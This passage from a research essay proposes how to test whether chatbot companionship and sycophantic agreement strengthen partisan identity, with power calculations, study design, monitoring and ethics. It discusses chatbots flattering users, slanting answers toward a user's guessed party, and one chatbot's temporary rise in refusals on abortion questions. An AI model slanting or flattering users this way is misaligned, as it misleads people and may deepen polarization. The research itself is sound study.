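Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and found it more competent and useful. Memory and profiles made no detectable difference to closeness. After the first session, though, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with one without personalization, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalize were probably responsible. The gap narrowed later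 in the week for people whose chatbot had a profile.

In this study, people's familiarity with the chatbot mattered more than its knowledge of them. That fits the small gains from personalization in the British persuasion experiments. But memory could still matter for politics, because people told the chatbot more personal details as the week went on, and the number grew faster when it had a memory. The more Carol tells a chatbot about her life, the more easily it can guess her party and slant its answers toward that party.

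In a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to warm and chatty. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy.

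People with a relationship-seeking chatbot became more attached to it than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and rated their sadness when the conversations ended about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. But they felt less and less understood by it. People who discussed personal matters were more likely than people who debated policy to want to discuss problems with the chatbot or act on what it said. This difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

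This last result fits poorly with the idea that chatbots will gain political influence through friendship with users. The strongest bonds formed in non-political conversations, while a month of policy debates produced weaker ones. A chatbot could still bring up politics once a bond has formed, as a friend might, but it is unknown whether the user would listen or feel annoyed.

People use AI for companionship often enough for the question to matter. Kirk and colleagues surveyed these participants before the trial, and 33% said they had used AI for socializing, company or emotional support in the previous year. For 8% this was a weekly habit, and for 4% a daily one. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship. A company studying this could therefore not limit itself to users of companion apps.

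Research on companion chatbots has followed people for longer, but with other questions in mind:

| Study | Length | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, relationship advice | Five days | Closeness, taking advice, sharing personal details |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Appeal, attachment to the chatbot, well-being |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Replika | Three weeks | Social health and relationships |
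| *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) | One month, weekly chats | Perceptions of the chatbot |
| *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Character.AI | About a year | Well-being and contact with people |

None of these studies is about party identity or reports a link between it and memory, trust or companionship. Long-term use is also hard to study. In the year-long study, 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users who took the first survey answered the second, and about a quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

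In the basic income experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform before the quiet arguments began and 0.021 among people who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, trust made a very small effect about three times as large.

Companionship might also loosen partisan identity. After five days of asking a chatbot for advice, people in two of the three groups in *Tailored to you* felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The study had no group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused this. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship was associated with less contact with people. If Carol spent her evenings with a chatbot instead of her politically active friends, she would have fewer occasions to say "we" about the Democrats. Denise might skip choir practice and lose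 the company that keeps her on good terms with Republicans. Both outcomes are consistent with Huddy and Bankert's account of how social ties maintain a party attachment, but nobody has tested either.

### What would a small weekly effect add up to?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open whether the effects of repeated conversations build up. The answer depends mostly on how fast each one fades. Suppose that a week of talking with a chatbot makes Carol 0.1 points warmer toward the Democrats on the feeling thermometer, which is far too little for her or a researcher to notice. If she keeps a share *r* of any gain from one week to the next, her total gain after *n* weeks is:

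total = 0.1 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If nothing fades, *r* is 1 and the total is 0.1 times the number of weeks. If every gain halves each week, *r* is 0.5. In the social media pilot, opinions faded by very roughly 18% a week, which gives an *r* of 0.82.

| After | Nothing fades | Fades as in the pilot (18% a week) | Halves every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 weeks | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
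| 12 weeks | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 52 weeks | 5.2 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

If none of the effect fades, Carol ends the year 5.2 points warmer toward her party, more than twice the difference that Kim and colleagues found between an in-party bot that agreed and one that disagreed. If half of her accumulated gain fades each week, she ends the year 0.2 points warmer. She reaches that level within about two months and stays there because each week's new gain only replaces what she has lost. To end the year 5 points warmer despite this fading, she would have to gain 2.5 points every week, and an effect that large would show up in an ordinary experiment.

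Warmth may fade even faster. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured gains that shrank by about 90% in a week. At that rate, Carol's total would never pass 0.12 points.

In the basic income experiment, the effect did not appear to accumulate either. In seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, the estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend. But this is a weak test, since many people did not encounter their first argument until the last three weeks.

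The calculation also assumes that every week adds the same amount, but the weekly gain could shrink as the novelty wears off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots were at first 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but 4 points more engaging after 20 sessions. The weekly gain could instead grow if feeling more like a Democrat made Carol raise politics more often and gave the chatbot more to agree with.

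Party attachment may also fade more slowly than opinions about social media do. People who received the Connecticut letter were still more likely to identify with a party about four months later, perhaps because many had registered and stayed registered. If a chatbot persuaded Denise to register with a party or join its local committee, she might forget the conversation within a week but would still get the committee's emails and see its members every month.

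## How would one test for effects on identity?

The most direct test would randomly assign several thousand people to different chatbots for about six months and ask them about their party before, during and after. About 2,000 people per group should be enough to detect a 2-point change in affective polarization, but detecting a change in social sorting would take several times as many. Nobody appears to have run such a study, but Velez and colleagues, who tested subtle arguments about basic income for eight weeks, have solved many of the practical problems.

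### What to measure

Researchers should specify in advance that the main outcome is the strength of partisan identity, measured by asking people whether they say "we" when talking about their party and whether they take criticism of it personally. If they instead tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

Warmth toward the in-party and the out-party should be measured separately, since only a change in the in-party rating provides much evidence about attachment. The standard party identification question is also worth including, mainly because decades of other surveys have used it. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* describes a nine-item scale, and its 2025 appendix includes test-retest statistics, which measure how consistently the same people answer on different occasions.

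Surveys could also ask what share of each party's supporters people think are evangelical, rich or in a union, and how warmly they feel toward such groups. These answers might change before identity does. In two long-running American panels, Robison and Moskowitz found that people whose feelings about the parties' social groups were more polarized had more extreme and better-sorted partisan identities four years later. That is a correlation, but it makes these feelings a plausible early sign of a change in identity.

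To measure social sorting, the survey also needs questions about ordinary life, such as how often people go to church, who their friends are, where they eat and which chatbot they use.

### Which groups to compare

The study needs at least three groups: people with no chatbot, people with a neutral one, and people with one that agrees with them. Comparing the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one gives the effect of agreement. Comparing the neutral chatbot with none gives the effect of using a chatbot at all, including any time it takes away from friends.

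The group without a chatbot is the hardest to maintain, because many people already use chatbots and some would keep using one in secret. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use chatbots, pay a random third of them not to use any, and ask all participants about their chatbot use outside the study. If a third of the people paid to abstain used a chatbot anyway, the measured effect would shrink by roughly a third.

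The neutral and agreeing chatbots should run on the same model and differ only in a few lines of instructions. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues tested draft instructions by replaying the opening messages of participants' real conversations. With the first draft, the chatbot brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when instructed to argue for it but in only 2 of 40 when instructed to argue against it, so they rewrote the instructions. In an identity study, replays would show how often the agreeing chatbot's answers differ noticeably from the neutral one's.

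With enough money, researchers could split the agreeing group in two. The chatbot would agree with one half only about policies, and with the other half about both policies and the parties. This would test whether agreement about policy is enough to change people's attachment to a party.

### How long should it last?

Eight weeks is probably too short, because politics rarely comes up. Over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues recorded only about one conversation about the midterms for every two participants. At that rate, a participant would have one or two in six months. Recruiting people who already talk politics with chatbots would raise the number, but the results would then apply mostly to people like Carol.

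Researchers should ask some questions while people are using the chatbot. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys inside participants' X feeds, and over ten days people answered the question about the other party an average of about 13 times. Reducing hostile posts made people feel 3.2 degrees warmer toward the other party in these surveys, compared with 2.1 degrees in the survey afterward. A study that asked only at the end could miss part of an effect that fades quickly.

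The surveys should also continue for at least six months after people stop using the assigned chatbot, even if nothing has changed by then, because Highton and Kam's long panel suggests that party identity may respond slowly.

### How many people would it take?

The number depends on how widely people's answers vary, how small an effect the researchers want to detect, and how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. The usual formula is:

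people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ effect²

SD is the standard deviation of the outcome, and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which is the chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Suppose the standard deviation is 30 and the effect is 2 points. Without an earlier measure, r is 0:

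2 × 7.84 × 900 ÷ 4 ≈ 3,530 people per group

If people answered the same question before the study and their two answers correlate at 0.85, the number falls to 3,530 × (1 − 0.85²), or about 980.

Two points is a sensible target. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1-degree effect with about three years of the rise in hostility between American partisans. If answers on the partisan identity scale vary as much as they did in the Netherlands, an effect of the same relative size would be about 0.03 points. This is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on one of the eight questions.

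Kim and colleagues published standard deviations that can replace the assumed 30. They did not report correlations, but we can estimate them roughly from the margins of error a month after the conversation. The sample sizes below are all for a 2-point effect.

| Outcome | SD | People per group, no earlier measure | Implied r after a month | People per group, with earlier measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
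| Affective polarization | 29.7 | 3,470 | 0.80 | 1,250 |
| Warmth toward in-party | 19.4 | 1,470 | 0.76 | 620 |
| Warmth toward out-party | 23.8 | 2,220 | 0.84 | 650 |

Over six months the correlation would probably be lower. At a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect on affective polarization would require about 1,770 people per group. If a fifth of participants dropped out, researchers would have to start with about 2,200 per group, or 6,600 in all. Paying them for six months at Velez and colleagues' weekly rate would cost almost $700,000. Paying them only for surveys would be cheaper and leave their use of the chatbot more natural.

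Asking the outcome question both before and after the treatment can make the measured effect somewhat smaller. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six well-known experiments in three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total. They randomly varied whether people answered the question before the treatment as well as after it. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller among people who had also answered before, typically by about a fifth. They still recommend the earlier measure in most cases because it makes estimates much more precise. If a 2-point effect shrank to 1.6, the required sample would grow by 56%, but leaving out the earlier measure would increase it far more.

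A more expensive problem is that many participants may never receive the treatment, as happened in the basic income experiment. If an agreeing chatbot moved the people it reached by 2 points but reached only half of the participants, the average effect would be 1 point, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

### Sorting needs a different calculation

Warmth toward a party can change in one person, but sorting, meaning how closely party lines up with traits such as churchgoing, can only be measured across a population. Sorting falls if a Democrat starts going to church more often and rises if a Republican does. The average change in churchgoing therefore doesn't show whether sorting has changed.

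For a single trait, the simplest measure is the gap between the parties:

sorting = Republicans' average − Democrats' average

effect on sorting = sorting with the agreeing chatbot − sorting with the neutral chatbot

Here is an invented result, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans in each group:

| Go to church at least monthly | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
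| Neutral chatbot | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Agreeing chatbot | 27% | 53% | 40% | 26 points |

Overall churchgoing is the same with both chatbots, but the gap between the parties is 6 points wider with the agreeing one. The correlation between party and churchgoing is 0.27 with the agreeing chatbot and 0.20 with the neutral one. Researchers could repeat this for each trait on a list chosen in advance and average the changes.

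Researchers should run the calculation twice, once with the party people named at the start and once with the party they named at the end. The first would isolate changes in habits, while the second would also count people who switched parties.

Measuring sorting takes a much larger sample than measuring a change in average opinion, because the estimate compares two differences, each based on half the people. For an effect of the same size, the margin of error doubles, so the required sample quadruples. One experiment that Jordan and colleagues repeated measured how much further apart Democrats and Republicans moved when told which party favors importing prescription drugs from Canada. Its margins of error were about twice as large as those in the experiments on average opinion.

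Without a baseline measurement, detecting the 6-point change in churchgoing would take about 4,000 people per group, and detecting a 2-point change would take about 36,000. Researchers would also have to recruit Republicans deliberately, since only 16% of participants in the basic income experiment were registered Republicans, compared with 51% who were registered Democrats.

### What if participants guess the purpose?

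People who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. The evidence suggests this effect is usually small. *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) reports tests with more than 12,000 participants in which researchers told some people, chosen at random, what the experiment was meant to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change them.

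But even small demand effects may be too large here. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) presents a way to put limits on how much demand effects could matter, by deliberately creating them. In the proposed study, researchers could tell some people that they expected the chatbot to strengthen party loyalty and tell others that they expected it to weaken loyalty. The difference between the two groups' answers would suggest how far guessing could distort the results. The paper's limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. For affective polarization, that is almost 4 points, or twice the effect the proposed study would be designed to detect.

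*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that estimating limits on their size works well when doubts remain. To make a study's purpose harder to guess, researchers could ask about parties in a survey that also covers health, shopping and technology. Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were contributing diverse opinions for AI training. Kim and colleagues point out that when every group talks with a similar chatbot, participants would have to guess both the topic and which comparison the researchers cared about. This helps more when comparing agreeing chatbots with neutral ones than when comparing either with no chatbot, because people know whether they have talked with a chatbot.

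### Dropout, elections and changing chatbots

Random dropout doesn't bias the comparison, but people may be quicker to quit a chatbot that doesn't agree with them. Suppose 10% of the neutral group leaves, nobody leaves the agreeing group, and those who leave feel 20 points warmer toward their party than the rest of the neutral group. The neutral group's average would then fall by 2 points although nobody's feelings had changed, and the agreeing chatbot would appear to have strengthened attachment.

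Researchers can correct for uneven dropout if they asked about warmth at the start, but not if people leave because their feelings changed during the study. The best protection is to keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot. In the basic income experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey, so a long study can keep dropout even. Equal rates don't prove that the same kinds of people left, so Piccardi and colleagues also tested whether the characteristics of people who left differed between groups, and found no sign that they did.

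An election shifts feelings in every group, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But it can change the size of the chatbot's effect, because people talk about politics with chatbots more when a vote is near. A study that ran only during a campaign might find an effect that would be absent a year later. Starting some participants in spring and others in fall would help separate the effect of how long people use a chatbot from the effect of when they use it.

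The chatbot may also change during the study. Researchers who run their own platform can keep the same model and instructions throughout, as Velez and colleagues kept their instruction about basic income. A study is more realistic if participants use a commercial chatbot, but the company may update the model at any time. Researchers would have to ask it the same questions every day to know what treatment participants were getting.

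### When does "no effect" mean no effect?

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect a larger one. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, such as 2 points, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, the data rule out an increase or decrease that large.

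The table applies this to five differences in earlier experiments with chatbots. None was statistically significant.

| Difference | Estimate (points) | 90% interval | Rules out 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: warmth toward out-party a month after an out-party bot agreed | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Same study: warmth toward in-party a month after an in-party bot disagreed | −0.6 | −2.03 to 0.9 | No, narrowly |
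| Same study: affective polarization a month after an out-party bot agreed | −1.2 | −3.1 to 0.6 | No |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: warmth toward out-party a week after an out-party bot | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 | No |
| Same paper: warmth toward out-party after a chat about cats and dogs instead of Space Invaders | −0.1 | −3.0 to 2.8 | No |

Only one of the five results rules out an effect of 2 points. In the last row, the two groups had almost identical averages, but with about 240 people in each, a true difference of nearly 3 points is still possible. The one-week result is also less reliable than its interval suggests, because many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero.

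If the true effect is zero, ruling out a 2-point effect with 80% power takes only 9% more people than detecting one. Ruling out a 1-point effect takes four times as many people as ruling out a 2-point effect. A study that recruited enough people to do this could report a useful result even if the chatbots had no effect.

### What could existing tests add?

Researchers could easily add much of this to persuasion tests they are already running. Two feeling thermometers, the party question and the four-item version of the identity scale add up to seven or eight questions. Asking them after the issue questions would keep them from affecting the main results. The earlier measure could come from a separate survey some days before, so that participants don't start a conversation about taxes with their party in mind.

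The basic income experiment compared 1,154 people with 1,412 others. Asking them a thermometer question before and after would have given the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect on affective polarization, assuming that scores varied as much as they did for Kim and colleagues and that the before and after scores had a correlation of 0.8. This would have tested only whether quiet arguments about basic income change how people feel about the parties, but it would have been the first direct evidence from weeks of everyday use.

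### Monitoring what chatbots say

Experiments take months, and the chatbots may have changed by the time one is finished. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (August 2026), Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should put the same questions to chatbots every day or week and keep the answers. Answers vary at random, depend on the user and the surrounding software, and often disappear. Researchers also can't find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time.

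Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, runs queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it found that GPT-5 was refusing to answer prompts about abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't say whether OpenAI caused the change, but a single audit would probably have missed it.

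To test for effects on partisan identity, a monitoring system would need prompts about the parties' supporters as well as policy. These could request a joke about Democrats, a description of a typical Republican, or advice about a brother-in-law who votes the other way. The system should send these prompts from accounts whose histories suggest different politics and score the answers for warmth and stereotypes.

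Researchers need such records to know which dates to examine, although the records can't show how answers affect people. Suppose one company's chatbot suddenly became much more willing to insult the other party, while its rivals stayed the same. Researchers could use a panel survey that already asked people about their party and their chatbot to compare how party attachment changed among that chatbot's users and among users of the others.

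Monitoring also provides little information about what people ask. Only the companies can see, across all their users, how many people talk about political parties, how often each person does so, what replies they get, and whether this changes over months of use. Companies could also give a random half of their users a less sycophantic version, then survey both groups. With hundreds of millions of users, they could detect effects far too small for an academic study to find.

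Metaxa and Engler doubt that researchers can depend on this, since social media companies have repeatedly restricted access to their data. Data linking party loyalty to private conversations would also be very sensitive. A company could reduce the privacy risk by publishing only averages for large groups.

### Is it acceptable to make people more partisan?

An experiment with an agreeing chatbot might make some participants more hostile to their neighbors. Piccardi and colleagues took a similar risk when they increased the number of hostile posts some people saw, which made them colder toward the other party. A university ethics board approved the study, participants consented and could withdraw, and the extra posts already existed on X. The researchers argued that this added no risk beyond what platforms already impose, but they did not check whether the coldness wore off.

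That argument applies less well to a chatbot told to insult Republicans, because the researchers would be creating the hostile material themselves. It applies better to a chatbot that participants already use. Researchers could leave some people with its usual behavior and give others a less sycophantic version. The difference between the groups would estimate the effect of agreement, and nobody would get a more partisan chatbot than they already had. In the X experiment, removing hostile posts had nearly as large an effect as adding them, so a study that only reduces exposure can still be informative.

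Because strengthening hatred of the other party is more troubling than strengthening attachment to one's own, the agreeing chatbot could support users' policy views and speak well of their party, but decline to join in when they disparage its opponents. The study would then leave out the most plausible way for sycophancy to affect party feeling. Researchers could study that separately by counting how often ordinary chatbots join in, without assigning anyone to a chatbot that does.

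Consent is harder to settle, because a full explanation would tell participants what the study is about. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information but did not name the topic. An identity study could add that the chatbot might affect how participants feel about political groups, and explain the rest afterward. The study could also stop early if the monthly surveys showed hostility rising by more than an agreed amount.
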